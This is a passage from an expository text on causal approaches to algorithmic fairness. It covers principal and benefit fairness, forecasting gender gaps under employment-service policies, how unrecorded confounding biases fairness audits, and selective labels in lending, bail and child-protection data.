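The independence assumption means that, once a doctor has read a patient's record, knowing that the patient would have a heart attack after PCI would not help predict how the patient would do after a bypass. This is hard to believe, because any unrecorded frailty would probably raise the risks of both procedures. The error could be large. In the bail example, if the two outcomes were independent across all of Group A, the preventable share would be 0.58 × 0.58, or 0.34, instead of 0.28.

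Ignorability is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues used demographic details, diagnoses, medications and insurance, but the choice between these procedures depends heavily on which arteries are blocked and how badly. If men more often had the pattern of blockages that calls for a bypass, part of the gap would reflect appropriate treatment. They got nearly identical results after dropping insurance and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation from the record, which gives some reassurance about social circumstances but doesn't address differences in anatomy.

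Another result casts doubt on the outcome data. The largest stratum for both sexes was the patients who would have a heart attack within a year whichever procedure they had. Such a high rate would be extraordinary. The hospital's codes may have inflated it by counting the heart attacks that had brought patients in for treatment. The study also excluded patients whose race or gender was missing, and race was missing for half the patients in the hospital's database. The study gives good reason to look into how the hospital chooses patients for bypass surgery, but its percentages for each stratum deserve little trust.

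### The objection from better alternatives

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that an institution should not design its policy to satisfy principal fairness, even if it could identify the strata perfectly. Their theorem about college admissions covers this standard as well as counterfactual equalized odds, so a policy that satisfies principal fairness almost always has an alternative that every decision-maker they consider would prefer.

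The proof starts from these decision-makers' shared ranking of applicants within each group. They all want the college to take the highest-ranked applicants from each group, so any policy without a better alternative sets a cut-off for each. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. The college can choose it to equalise admission rates in one stratum, but the rates in the other strata will then match only by coincidence. The proof requires that few applicants tie in the ranking, because admitting tied applicants by lottery would give the college more ways to adjust the rates. The proof does not depend on potential outcomes, and Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds.

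One reply is that the theorem leaves out people who care about equal treatment for its own sake. It assumes decision-makers who value an applicant according to the record alone, typically the chance of graduating plus a bonus for diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong for equally able applicants to have different chances because of their group has a different aim, and the "better" policy may work against it. This reply is sound but may not persuade the applicants concerned. In the simulated college, the "better" policy admits more people from the disadvantaged group than the fairness rule does, so it is hard to defend the rule on their behalf.

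An institution's aims may also be unfair. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) traces some unfair decisions to the utility function, the measure of success that an institution tries to maximise. If a college's measure undervalues one group, a policy that scores badly on it is not necessarily bad. But that is a reason to change the measure, and the paper also warns that constraints such as equalized odds can be inappropriate whether or not the measure is fair.

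The theorem also does not show how much better the alternative is, or cover policies that satisfy the standard only approximately. It concerns how to design policies, while Kallus and Zhou offer their measures mainly for auditing them. A hospital can investigate why it gives fewer bypasses to women who need them without forcing the rates to match. The theorem still matters for audits, because if nearly every policy without a better alternative has unequal rates in some stratum, a gap is not in itself evidence that anyone acted unfairly.

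Nilforoshan and colleagues propose that institutions estimate the consequences of each policy and choose the one with the best results, including diversity if they value it. A revised version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the same case more broadly and compares designing a fair algorithm to designing public policy. This approach still needs unconfoundedness when the estimates come from past decisions, but in the admissions example it needs only Y(1), the chance of graduating if admitted, rather than both potential outcomes.

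### Equal treatment at equal expected benefit

Plecko and Bareinboim, in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, object that principal fairness takes the viewpoint of an oracle who knows both potential outcomes. A doctor knows only the record. They therefore compare people with the same expected benefit. If Y = 1 now stands for a good outcome such as survival, the benefit is:

Δ(x,a) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x, a]

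Benefit fairness requires D ⊥ A | Δ. Strong ignorability is enough to identify Δ, because Δ is a difference between two averages and does not depend on how each person's two potential outcomes pair up. Benefit fairness also avoids the conflict with achieving the best total outcome. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that an institution with limited places achieves that outcome by treating the people who would benefit most first, and that this policy satisfies benefit fairness if any lottery at the cut-off gives both groups the same odds.

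In one example, the severity of a patient's cancer runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of survival by a third of the severity. The benefit at each level of severity is the same for both sexes, and the hospital operates whenever severity exceeds one half. This satisfies benefit fairness. But men in the example tend to be more severely ill, so the hospital operates on 7/8 of the men whom surgery would save and only 1/2 of the women whom it would save. An auditor using principal fairness would object, although the hospital could not have saved more lives with the same number of operations.

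Plecko and Bareinboim also studied 50,827 intensive care patients in Boston. Doctors put 5,404 of them on ventilators. Plecko and Bareinboim ranked the patients by estimated benefit from ventilation and divided them into tenths. In every tenth, women were less likely than men to receive it. The estimates used age, sex, a score for organ failure, breathing rate and blood oxygen. Doctors can also see how hard a patient is struggling to breathe, so unconfoundedness is a strong assumption here too.

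Benefit fairness has its own weakness, because it sets no standard for the records an institution keeps. Suppose a treatment would help 300 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups and harm nobody. In the first group, the record shows who those 300 are, so their benefit is 1 and everyone else's is 0. In the second, the record is uninformative and everyone's benefit is 0.3. An agency with 300 places would give all of them to the first group. Benefit fairness holds automatically because no two people in different groups have the same benefit, yet the agency helps everyone it could in the first group and nobody in the second.

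Kallus and Zhou had this kind of disparity in mind when they pointed out that the agency usually chooses what to record. Given what it has recorded, the agency in this example is making the best use of its places. It could treat the second group better only by finding out more about them, and an audit that checked only benefit fairness would give it no reason to do so.

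## Predicting how a new policy changes gaps between groups

Before introducing a risk score, an authority may want to know whether using it will widen or narrow the gaps in outcomes between groups. Zezulka and Genin ask this about public employment services, which use scores to estimate who will become long-term unemployed and to help decide who gets a place on a training course. In the Swiss records they studied, 43.6 percent of women and 39.7 percent of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. They call forecasting such a gap before a policy begins "prospective fairness".

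The employment service in Flanders contacts the people with the highest risk first. The Austrian proposal instead favoured people with middling scores, because its advocates thought courses made little difference to people with very good or very bad prospects. Both policies can use the same score, so an audit of the score alone cannot show which would widen the gap.

### Scores that stop being fair

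Using a score can also undo the fairness that its developers built into it. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, start from how outcomes depend on decisions. Among people who are alike in everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, recorded or not:

P(Y = 1) = (1 − π)·P(Y(0) = 1) + π·P(Y(1) = 1)

Here π is these people's chance of treatment. A new score is supposed to change π, and a change in π changes how often Y occurs, even if the people and the effects of treatment stay the same. Any fairness measure that involves Y can then change too.

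In their example, Y = 1 means that a loan applicant becomes a homeowner. Low-income applicants of either sex have a 30 percent chance of getting a loan. Their chance of becoming homeowners is 81 percent with a loan and 30 percent without one. About 45 percent of them therefore become homeowners, so a prediction that they will not is right for 55 percent of each sex. Suppose lenders respond to this prediction by trying to help one sex, and approve loans for 90 percent of its low-income applicants. Of all low-income applicants of that sex, 76 percent then become homeowners. Because the extra loans helped, the prediction is now right for only 24 percent of them, while it is still right for 55 percent of low-income applicants of the other sex.

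Mishler and Dalmasso show that a score that is fair at training can become unfair in use. Zezulka and Genin describe this result as though the change were inevitable. If the lenders had raised approvals equally for both sexes, the prediction would have become less accurate for both but remained as reliable for one as for the other.

A score that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds before deployment will still satisfy it afterwards, provided that the population and its potential outcomes stay the same, because the decision does not affect Y(0). This holds without unconfoundedness, although checking whether a score satisfies the criterion usually requires it. A policy that uses such a score can still widen the gap in outcomes between groups.

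### Five assumptions and a formula

Zezulka and Genin prove that data from before a policy change can predict the gap after it if five assumptions hold:

- **Consistency.** This must hold both before and after the change.
- **Unconfoundedness.** This too must hold both before and after, for each potential outcome given x and a.
- **No unprecedented decisions.** The new policy makes a given decision about people with a given record only if the old policy sometimes did.
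- **Stable effects.** Among people with the same x and a, the distribution of each potential outcome stays the same.
- **No feedback.** The mix of x and a among the people concerned stays the same.

The third assumption is a weaker form of positivity. It allows the old policy to have never assigned a course to people with a certain record, as long as the new policy never will either.

Their Theorem 1 then gives each group's future rate:

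P_after(Y = 1 | a) = Σ P_before(Y = 1 | x, a, d) · P_before(x | a) · P_after(d | x, a)

The sum runs over every record x and decision d that can occur under the new policy. The first term is the rate of long-term unemployment among past clients with that record who received that decision, and the second is the share of the group that has that record. Both come from existing data. The third term describes the new policy. An automatic rule determines this term, but if staff only consult the score, the researcher has to guess how they will respond.

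The second term can come from old data because there is no feedback. Justifying the first term takes three steps:

P_after(Y = 1 | x, a, D = d)

= P_after(Y(d) = 1 | x, a), by consistency and unconfoundedness after the change

= P_before(Y(d) = 1 | x, a), by stable effects

= P_before(Y = 1 | x, a, D = d), by consistency and unconfoundedness before the change

Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, illustrate the method with an invented employment service. In a simplified version, the service has 1,000 female and 1,000 male clients, and it records only their sex and whether they have care duties, which 600 of the women and 200 of the men do. It has 800 places on a course and has been assigning them by lottery. The rates of long-term unemployment are the same for both sexes:

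| | No course | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Care duties | 80% | 60% |
| No care duties | 50% | 30% |

The service could give the 800 places to the 800 people with care duties, who are at the highest risk. Or it could treat these people as hopeless cases and hold a lottery among the other 1,200. Under the first policy, the formula gives a rate for women of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56. The full results are:

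| Policy | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among everyone | 60.0% | 48.0% | 12.0 points |
| Places for people with care duties | 56.0% | 52.0% | 4.0 points |
| Lottery among the others | 62.7% | 45.3% | 17.3 points |

The overall rate is 54 percent in every case, so the choice of policy affects only who stays unemployed. The original model, which also includes education, produces almost the same gaps of 12, 4 and 17 points, and its overall rate hardly changes either.

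### When staff see the score

The theorem requires unconfoundedness under a policy that has not yet started. Showing staff a score does not by itself violate this requirement, because the score is calculated from the record, so people with the same record have the same score.

Introducing a score risks changing how staff use their private knowledge. In the invented service, caseworkers' impressions of their clients had no influence on the lottery. Assume that the course harms nobody and that, of 100 clients with care duties, 60 would stay unemployed with or without it, 20 would find work either way, and 20 would find work only if they took it. The service now sets aside 50 places for these 100 people and lets caseworkers choose who gets them. The formula predicts that 70 will stay unemployed, because it treats the 50 as typical of the 100. The number could fall to 60 if caseworkers recognised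 and chose everyone the course would help, or rise to 80 if they chose only people for whom it made no difference. The researcher could not foresee either outcome from the old data, because the lottery was unconfounded.

Many institutions want staff to use private knowledge in this way. Grote and Buchholz note in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap* that a doctor might override a risk estimate because of something the model cannot take into account, such as a patient's red face or reported chest pain. Well-judged overrides help patients but violate unconfoundedness. A researcher can therefore forecast the effects of an automatic rule more confidently than those of a score that staff can ignore.

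### Simulating the two policies in Switzerland

Zezulka and Genin's final Swiss data cover 64,296 people, and they ran their simulation on half of that group. Caseworkers could assign clients to vocational training, computer courses, language courses, job search programmes, employment programmes, personality training or no programme. About three-quarters of clients received no programme, and most of the others went to a job search programme. The outcome was whether a client was unemployed for 12 unbroken months after the programme began.

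Zezulka and Genin used doubly robust estimates to predict each person's risk of long-term unemployment under each option. On average, vocational and computer courses each reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points, and language courses by about 5. Job search and employment programmes appeared to increase it by 2 to 3 points.

They then built three risk scores. The first had no fairness constraint. They pushed the second towards statistical parity, which requires similar predictions for women and men, and the third towards equal opportunity, which requires the score to identify the same share of the long-term unemployed in each group. They used each score to make a Flemish-style list, in order of risk, and an Austrian-style list, which put the middle 40 percent first. Clients took places in the order of the list, each joining the programme with the largest estimated benefit that still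 had room. The table gives the predicted rates of long-term unemployment as percentages and the gaps in percentage points, calculated before rounding:

| Policy and score | Women | Men | Gap | Gap with five times as many places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual assignments | 43.6 | 39.7 | 3.9 | |
| Flemish-style, unconstrained | 40.4 | 37.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Flemish-style, statistical parity | 40.8 | 36.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
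| Flemish-style, equal opportunity | 40.9 | 36.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Austrian-style, unconstrained | 40.5 | 37.1 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Austrian-style, statistical parity | 40.8 | 36.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Austrian-style, equal opportunity | 40.8 | 36.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

All six combinations reduced the overall rate from 41.4 to 38.6 percent, so passing over the people at highest risk did not make the Austrian-style policy more efficient. With the unconstrained score, the Flemish-style policy also reduced the gap between citizens and non-citizens from 15.8 to 9.5 points.

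The scores constrained to be fair produced larger gender gaps because women were at higher risk. The unconstrained score reflected this and was roughly calibrated for both sexes. The constraints made the distribution of women's scores more like men's, so the scores underestimated women's risk and women moved down the lists. Women and men then received roughly equal numbers of places in effective programmes, unemployment fell by similar amounts for both, and the gap stayed about the same. With the unconstrained score, more of these places went to women.

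In their abstract, Zezulka and Genin write that the constraints also undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall. Their tables do not support this, because the overall rates for the three scores differ by at most 0.1 point under the same policy. The constraints mainly changed who benefited. Under the Flemish-style policy with the existing number of places, switching from the unconstrained score to the equal opportunity score would leave about 70 more women and 70 fewer men long-term unemployed.

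Zezulka and Genin do not conclude that fairness constraints always do harm. In this simulation, a high score usually led to help. If an institution instead refused help to people with high scores, lowering women's scores might get women more help.

### Which results depend on which assumption

Showing that the unconstrained score gives women more places requires no causal assumption, because this follows from the scores and the rules for using them. The predicted unemployment rates, however, depend on unconfoundedness. If caseworkers sent the clients they privately thought most employable on computer courses, some of the 11-point reduction comes from who went, and the simulation overstates what the courses would achieve. The order of the three scores is more robust and should hold as long as the programmes help the women and men whose places depend on which score the service uses.

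The gaps are also more uncertain than the table suggests, because Zezulka and Genin did not account for the uncertainty in their estimates of individual effects. Choosing the best programme for each person makes this worse, because a programme may look best partly due to estimation error, which the simulation then counts as a benefit. They also ran a version that assigned programmes at random, which avoids this problem. Under the Flemish-style policy, the unconstrained score again produced a slightly smaller gap than the constrained scores, at 3.6 points compared with 3.9 and 4.0.

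They present the two versions as upper and lower bounds on what caseworkers with a score might achieve. But a caseworker who knows things that aren't in the record could do better than the best assignment based on the record, and one with poor judgement could do worse than chance.

The results for five times as many places depend heavily on stable effects. Only 423 people in the simulated population had taken vocational training, so the service would have to train more than 2,000 without any loss of quality, and there would have to be jobs for them. If a woman who completes a computer course gets a job that another applicant would otherwise have got, the course has helped her without reducing unemployment. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that a programme that works mainly this way would violate the assumption of stable effects.

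Displacement of this kind makes Y(0) worse for untrained people as the service trains more of their competitors. Its effect on the gender gap depends on who loses the jobs. If mostly untrained women lost them, much of the predicted fall in the gap to 0.9 points might not happen. Unconfoundedness does not rule this out, because even a lottery for a few hundred places would only show how much training helps someone when few others have it, and a large programme might help each person less.

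Zezulka and Genin concede that the assumption of no feedback is, strictly speaking, false, because some people whom the service helps into work will later become unemployed again with different records. They expect the effect to be small, since far more people are employed than unemployed.

### Predictions for people who disagree

Zezulka and Genin call supporters of the Austrian approach hawks and supporters of the Flemish approach doves. Hawks want to use public money efficiently, while doves want to help the people worst off. In 2025, Zezulka and Genin argued that institutions should give both sides the same estimates of what would happen to each person under each available decision.

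An ordinary forecast of high risk does not provide this. A dove may conclude from it that a client needs help, while a hawk may conclude that help would be wasted. If the hawk decides, the client gets no course and stays unemployed, so the forecast appears correct. This error is harder to detect than the one in the pneumonia project, where a rise in deaths among patients with asthma would eventually have alerted doctors.

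Some researchers propose algorithms that skip the forecast and recommend whom to help, given a stated goal. Zezulka and Genin object that such recommendations are of little use to people who do not share the goal. They imagine Harry, a hawk, and Doris, a dove, discussing whether to train a worker called Wallace. Harry has a list of the hundred people whom training would help most, which does not include Wallace. Wallace is on Doris's list of the hundred people in greatest need, but neither list shows how much training would help him.

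Suppose Doris and Harry learned that training would reduce Wallace's risk of long-term unemployment from 90 to 75 percent, and reduce the risk for the last person on Harry's list from 50 to 34 percent. Harry might then agree to train Wallace, since the loss in efficiency would be only one percentage point. If Wallace's risk would fall only to 89 percent, Doris might agree to give the place to someone else. Zezulka and Genin call predictions discourse-supportive if they allow everyone in a discussion to judge the options by their own values and by those of the others. Their example is the Swiss simulation, in which a policy that doves would favour did not increase overall unemployment, the outcome that concerns hawks.

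They also argue that modellers should not adjust predictions to steer staff towards good decisions. Caseworkers who noticed the adjustment might second-guess the scores, and policymakers could not use the adjusted predictions to debate what the goal should be.

Grote and Buchholz defend ordinary forecasts, arguing that causal methods typically rely on overly strong assumptions, such as unconfoundedness, which "cannot be presumed for real-world settings". Randomised trials are expensive and scarce in public health, whereas a team with enough data and expertise can train a good forecasting model in weeks. They also point out that some decisions need only a forecast. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know the chance of rain, but already knows that an umbrella will keep them dry.

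In the main example, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied 250,000 emergency visits and predicted the results of tests for heart attack. Doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Forecasts suit this problem because testing a patient does not change whether an artery is already blocked.

Zezulka and Genin accept that such problems exist, but reply that when a decision changes the outcome, relying on an ordinary forecast risks errors like the one about asthma. They leave open how often this happens. They also argue that newer methods, including doubly robust machine learning, make it feasible to estimate individual potential outcomes. This does not answer Grote and Buchholz's objection, because those methods still require unconfoundedness, as Zezulka and Genin acknowledge in a footnote.

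Forecasts often depend on an assumption similar to strong ignorability. Hospital records contain test results only for the patients whom doctors chose to test, so forecasting results for the others requires assuming that they resemble tested patients with the same record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer recognised this problem and checked whether untested patients had serious heart trouble within 30 days. An employment service that gives courses to the people with the highest forecast risk also assumes that the courses will help them, which is a claim about Y(1) as well as Y(0).

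Grote and Buchholz concede that causal methods may be indispensable for designing changes to a whole system, and say that forecasts work best when staff already know the right intervention. Liu (2024) uses a probabilistic model in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* to argue that predicting outcomes alone rarely leads to the most effective action, because there are often many possible interventions for each person. The Swiss service had six programmes to choose from, and the one it used most appeared to make long-term unemployment more likely.

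## How an unrecorded common cause biases fairness estimates

Counterfactual error rates, principal strata and forecasts of a new policy all use μ0(x,a), the mean outcome among untreated people with a given record. If staff act on something that the record omits and that also predicts the outcome, μ0 no longer equals the average Y(0) of everyone with that record. To find the error, split the true average into untreated and treated people:

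E[Y(0) | x,a] = (1 − π)·E[Y(0) | x,a,D = 0] + π·E[Y(0) | x,a,D = 1]

By consistency, μ0 equals E[Y(0) | x,a,D = 0]. Subtracting the true average from it gives:

μ0 − E[Y(0) | x,a] = π·(E[Y(0) | x,a,D = 0] − E[Y(0) | x,a,D = 1])

The bracket is the difference in outcomes without treatment between the people staff left alone and the people they treated. It is zero if unconfoundedness holds for Y(0).

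If staff pick out the people at greatest risk, the bracket is negative and μ0 is too low. This is the likely direction at a hotline, where workers who are better at sensing danger make the families they deal with appear safer. The Danish caseworker who invited only the most promising clients to a course would produce the opposite error, because the clients left out had worse prospects and their outcomes would overstate the risk of doing without the course.

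The error also depends on how often staff treat people with that record. If workers investigate 5 percent of families with a mild record, the error cannot exceed 5 percentage points, however much they know. If they investigate 90 percent of families with a serious record, a bracket of −0.3 produces an error of 27 points. Before a treatment exists, π is zero and the error disappears. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and Oberst, 2024) uses this fact to audit how doctors allocated the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid. It estimates patients' risk from data that predate the drug's use. This works if patients with a given record faced the same untreated risk before and after the drug arrived.

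### A false alarm

Suppose a hotline receives 2,000 calls about families in each of two groups, and half of the families in each group have a high score. In both groups, 40 percent of high-scoring families and 10 percent of low-scoring ones would have a new report if left alone. Half of the high-scoring families in each group also show a sign of danger during the call that nobody records. Among high-scoring families, the risk of a new report if left alone is 60 percent with the sign and 20 percent without it.

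In Group 0, workers miss the sign and investigate half of the high-scoring families regardless. In Group 1, perhaps because they share a language with the callers, they investigate 80 percent of the high-scoring families with the sign and 20 percent of those without it. Among low-scoring families, they investigate 20 percent of each group at random. The high-scoring families in Group 1 then divide as follows:

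| | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, would have a new report if left alone | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| Not investigated | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Of these, had a new report | 60 | 80 | 140 |

The auditor sees 140 new reports among 500 uninvestigated families and estimates the risk at 28 percent. The true risk is 40 percent, and the formula gives the error as 0.5 × (0.28 − 0.52) = −0.12. The auditor's estimate for Group 0 is correct. High-scoring families have a propensity score of 0.5 in both groups, so comparing investigation rates would not reveal that workers chose differently.

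Now suppose the auditor tests a flag that marks every high-scoring family:

| | True rate in both groups | Estimate for Group 0 | Estimate for Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 600/1,500 = 40% | 40% | 720/1,620 = 44% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 20% | 100/380 = 26% |

The flag appears to be worse for Group 1 in both respects, although it makes the same errors in each group. The biased estimate counts 120 high-scoring families as harmless when they are at risk. The score flagged these families, so they are counted as false positives. Leaving them out also shrinks the at-risk total, so the 100 at-risk families that the score missed make up a larger share of it.

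Acting on this audit could do serious harm. If the developers recalibrated the score, they would lower it from 0.40 to 0.28 for high-scoring families in Group 1. An agency that investigated every family scoring above 0.30 would then not investigate any of these 1,000 families, including the 400 at risk.

The agency also treats the groups differently, which the same records don't show. Workers investigate 280 of the 500 at-risk families in Group 1, or 56 percent, but only 220 of the 500 in Group 0, or 44 percent. An auditor who assumed unconfoundedness would estimate the Group 1 rate as 160 out of 380, or 42 percent, and conclude that the agency serves both groups about equally.

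### A real gap that disappears

Private knowledge can also hide a fault in the score. Suppose workers ignore the sign among high-scoring families but can often tell which low-scoring families in Group 1 are in danger. They investigate 200 of these 1,000 families, and 120 of the 200 would have had a new report if left alone. Another 80 of the 800 families they don't investigate have a new report. The true risk is therefore 20 percent, but the auditor sees only the 10 percent rate among the 800, which is the same as in Group 0.

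The score misses 200 of the 600 at-risk families in Group 1, or 33 percent. The auditor estimates 100 out of 500, or 20 percent, the same as for Group 0. If this reassured the agency and it began investigating only flagged families, it would miss the 120 at-risk families that its workers had been finding. This error is as damaging as the one in the false alarm, although workers investigate only a fifth of these families.

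### When equal errors cancel

When an auditor compares the average risk of two groups, the errors cancel only if the average error is the same in both. Similar staff insight into both groups does not guarantee this, even if the error for each kind of record is equal across groups, because the groups can have different mixes of records. Suppose μ0 is 12 points too low for every high-scoring family in either group and correct for the rest. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other have high scores, the average error is 9.6 points in one and 2.4 in the other, so the comparison is off by 7.2 points.

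Error rates are ratios, so the same error in μ0 for flagged families can change them by different amounts in different groups. Suppose that in a group riskier than Group 1 from the false alarm example, 1,000 of 2,000 families would have a new report if left alone. The score flags 800 of these and 400 of the others, so its true false positive and false negative rates are 40 and 20 percent, the same as for Group 1. If μ0 is also 12 points too low for the flagged families in this group, 144 of the 1,200 are counted as harmless instead of at risk. The estimated false positive rate becomes 544/1,144, or 48 percent, and the estimated false negative rate becomes 200/856, or 23 percent. The estimates for Group 1 are still 44 and 26 percent, so the auditor would report gaps of about three points, in opposite directions, between groups with the same true error rates.

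The false negative rate stays correct if μ0 is too low by the same proportion for flagged and unflagged families, because the proportion cancels from the top and bottom of the ratio. With estimates 30 percent below the truth, Group 1 would appear to have 280 flagged and 70 unflagged families at risk, and the false negative rate would still be 70/350, or 20 percent. But the false positive rate would rise to 44 percent, because the estimated numbers of harmless families would not change by the same proportion among flagged and unflagged families. Any error in the average risks of flagged and unflagged families changes at least one of the two rates, unless both face the same risk.

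### Decisions that remove the outcome

Nobody learns whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it, or whether a defendant who was detained before trial would have missed a court date. Researchers call such data selective labels because the institution's decision determines whose outcome gets recorded. Let D = 1 if the person is refused or detained, and let R = 1 if the dataset contains their outcome, so R = 1 − D.

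The hotline is different in one respect, as Coston and colleagues point out: the county records an outcome for every family, but under different decisions. For estimating Y(0), this makes little difference, since an investigated family's outcome does not reveal Y(0) either. The bias formula therefore applies to loans and bail without any change, with π as the chance of refusal or detention. The assumption that makes the error zero usually goes by another name in this setting, "missing at random":

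R ⊥ Y(0) | X, A

Some databases record missing outcomes as if they had been observed. A detained defendant cannot miss a hearing, so a court's records may show no misconduct. A model trained on those records would learn that the kinds of defendants judges usually detain are safe, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective.

Selective labels also make it possible for a policy to influence its own audit. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers lenders and others who make decisions repeatedly and measure fairness only among the people they accepted. <br>

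This 2026 paper notes that a policy trained to shrink that measure can learn to mask the true disparity, because the policy also determines whose outcomes enter the measure. Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions avoids this problem only if refused applicants resemble accepted ones with the same record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly concludes that data determine the best attainable combinations of accuracy and fairness exactly if outcomes are missing at random, but only partly otherwise.

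### Corrections that leave unfairness behind

Selective labels can make a fairness correction fail even without an unrecorded cause. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved this for rules that developers had adjusted, using data on past approvals, to treat creditworthy people in every group alike. Such a rule can still disadvantage the group that the past decisions disadvantaged.

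A hypothetical bank has two groups of applicants, each including 1,000 people who would repay a loan, half with strong records and half with weak ones. The bank used to approve 90 percent of applicants with strong records in both groups. It approved 90 percent of those with weak records in Group 0, but only 30 percent in Group 1. Nothing else influenced its decisions, so strong ignorability holds.

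A new rule approves everyone with a strong record and nobody else, which means half of the creditworthy applicants in each group. The bank's data contain only past approvals:

| Creditworthy applicants | Strong record | Weak record | Share the new rule approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, in the data | 450 | 450 | 50% |
| Group 1, in the data | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| Either group, all applicants | 500 | 500 | 50% |

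The rule seems to favour Group 1. To correct this, the developers also approve half of the applicants with weak records in Group 0, which raises that group's approval rate in the data to 75 percent. Among all creditworthy applicants, the corrected rule approves 75 percent of Group 0 and 50 percent of Group 1. The original rule appeared to favour Group 1 because the old bank was reluctant to lend to people in that group with weak records.

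Kallus and Zhou call this pattern, in which the bank approved applicants further down the ranking of creditworthiness in one group than in the other, "disparate benefit of the doubt." They proved that no unfairness remains if inclusion in the data depends on group membership alone. If the bank had approved 90 percent of Group 0 and 30 percent of Group 1 regardless of their records, the data for each group would contain the same mix of records as that group's applicants, and the correction would work.

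Which group the remaining unfairness harms can depend on details of the selection. Kallus and Zhou removed the people with the lowest incomes from data on credit card holders, and found that a corrected rule would disadvantage younger people over a range of cut-offs. When they instead removed those with the lowest income per dependant, a corrected rule would disadvantage older people.

If the bank kept its refused applications, inverse-probability weighting could solve the problem. Each of the 150 creditworthy people in Group 1 with weak records would count as 1/0.3 people, restoring the original 500. This remedy requires outcomes to be missing at random. Kallus and Zhou consider that assumption appropriate in their examples because decision-makers see only a person's characteristics, not the future outcome. This argument is inadequate because a loan officer who cannot see a future default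 may still see signs of one that the database lacks. Kallus and Zhou do acknowledge that the assumption can also fail if applicants with better prospects borrow elsewhere.

They applied the weighting to New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped people on the street and sometimes searched them. They trained a model on recorded stops to predict who was illegally carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. After they reweighted the stops to match the city's population, the estimated share of innocent people wrongly targeted was still 11 percent for white people, but 14 percent for Black people, 15 percent for Black Hispanic people and 20 percent for white Hispanic people.

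These figures are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it. The police keep no records of people they do not stop, so Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people stopped resembled everyone else in their other characteristics. But those characteristics include the officer's reasons for suspicion, and most passers-by would have given the officer none.

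### Comparisons with near-random decisions

A few studies have estimated how large these errors are in practice by comparing ordinary estimates with ones that exploit near-random assignment of cases to decision-makers. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used 595,186 New York City bail cases. If a judge received cases at random and released everyone, those cases would show how defendants in general behave when released. No judge in the data did this, so the researchers extrapolated from judges with high release rates. The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants, without using race as an input, and had it recommend release for 73 percent of all defendants, the city's actual rate.

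Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. An estimate from released defendants alone was 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the scope for bias was small in this setting. However, judges detained only about a quarter of defendants, which limits the error. The error could be much larger for a lender that refuses most applicants. The comparison also mixes recorded and unrecorded differences, because the sample of released defendants was not reweighted to match the records of all defendants.

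The error in an estimated gap can be small even when the errors in the estimated risks are larger. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024) fitted a simple model to released defendants' records, and the model predicted that 31 percent of white defendants and 34 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), by the same researchers, used near-random assignment to estimate these rates at about 35 and 44 percent. The two papers define the racial groups slightly differently, and the model left out race, which would account for some of the shortfall among Black defendants. But the shortfall in both groups is what one would expect if judges learn something at the hearing that the records lack. Correcting for selection reduced the model's squared prediction error by about 12.5 percent but hardly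 changed its measured discrimination.

The 2022 paper examines the judges' own decisions. Comparing cases from the same court and period, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the most conservative estimate of the gap was 4.2 points. The excess has a simple form:

Excess = (extra chance of release for defendants who would not commit misconduct) × (difference in risk between the groups)

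The published figures imply that the first term, an average over the two races, was about 28 points. The estimated difference in risk was 9 points, which gives an excess of roughly 2.5 points. The excess would be zero if judges could not tell who was risky, or if the groups had the same risk.

Holding defendants' criminal histories and charges fixed reduced the original gap from 6.8 to 5.2 points, closer to the corrected figure. This does not show that the records included what the judges knew, because holding these characteristics fixed also removes unfairness that works through them, for example if past policing gave Black defendants longer records than equally risky white defendants. The corrected figure is also uncertain because it depends on the method of extrapolation. Two other methods gave 5.4 points.

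In child protection, adjusting for recorded characteristics underestimated the racial gap. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, studied more than 200,000 allegations in Michigan, where cases are assigned nearly at random to both call workers and investigators. Among children with the same potential for later maltreatment at home, call workers passed calls about Black children to investigators 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children. The estimate adjusted for recorded characteristics was 3.7 points. For investigators' decisions to place children in foster care, the gap among children with the same potential for maltreatment was 1.7 points, nearly 70 percent larger than the adjusted estimate.

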